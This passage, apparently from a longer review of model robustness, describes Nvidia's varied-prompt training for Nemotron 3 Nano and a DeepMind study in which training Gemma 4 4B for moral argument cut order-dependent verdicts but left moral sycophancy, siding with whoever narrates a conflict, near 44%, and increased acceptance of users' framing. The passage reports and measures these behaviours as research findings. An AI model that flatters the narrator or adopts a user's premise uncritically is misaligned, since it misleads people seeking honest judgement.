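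Nvidia used varied instructions in training Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights. Accuracy in early versions of its Nemotron models differed by as much as 15 percentage points between phrasings of identical questions. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, describe the remedy:

1. Combine handwritten introductions with answer formats that a program can check, which gives 50 starting combinations.
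2. Have a model write new versions that vary in sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area and the order of the parts.
3. Use model judges to remove versions that are badly written or do not match the required answer format.
4. Attach the remaining versions to existing training questions, with 75% varied and 25% standard prompts.

Variation between prompts fell by roughly half on tests of science, general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming. This is better than most of Sadrieh and Štefánik's results, but they used new kinds of tasks and templates with a different structure. Nvidia had an easier problem because it varied only the instructions around a question. Greco and colleagues give only the approximate reduction, not the scores, and other parts of the training may have contributed to it. The training method still looks worthwhile for a company that knows which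 variations its users produce, but if the early 15-point difference had also halved, more than 7 points would remain.

### More consistent but no better at moral judgement

Training can make a model more consistent without improving its answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) reports such a case at Google DeepMind. The training rewarded good arguments and was meant to improve the moral judgement of Gemma 4 4B, a small model.

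One study took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, as encoded, either of two duties could be fulfilled, but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The model itself then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won most often.

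The table shows results on tests that the training did not use.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and the share of indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its judgement did not improve on any other measure in the table, and the drop on fables is larger than chance would explain. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt.

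Moral sycophancy here means siding with whichever party to a conflict tells the story. This is a failure of invariance if the narrator's identity should not decide who is in the right. Training therefore made the model less sensitive to the order of options but left it about as sensitive as before to who told the story. A test that only reversed the options would have shown a clear improvement and missed the remaining sensitivity to the narrator.

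The gain did not extend even to all tasks where order should not matter. When the model compared pairs of human-written arguments, swapping their order changed its preference in 29.9% of cases before training and 38.5% afterwards.

Adding four chosen examples to the prompt, without any training, reduced order flips further, to 2.1%. It also lowered moral sycophancy to 26.8%. But with the examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and classified 32 of 587 clear-cut cases as impossible to resolve, up from 5.

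De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's written reasoning, also reduced order flips without reducing sycophancy. The results do not show that training for consistency always has this effect, particularly since the training rewarded good arguments and consistency was a by-product.
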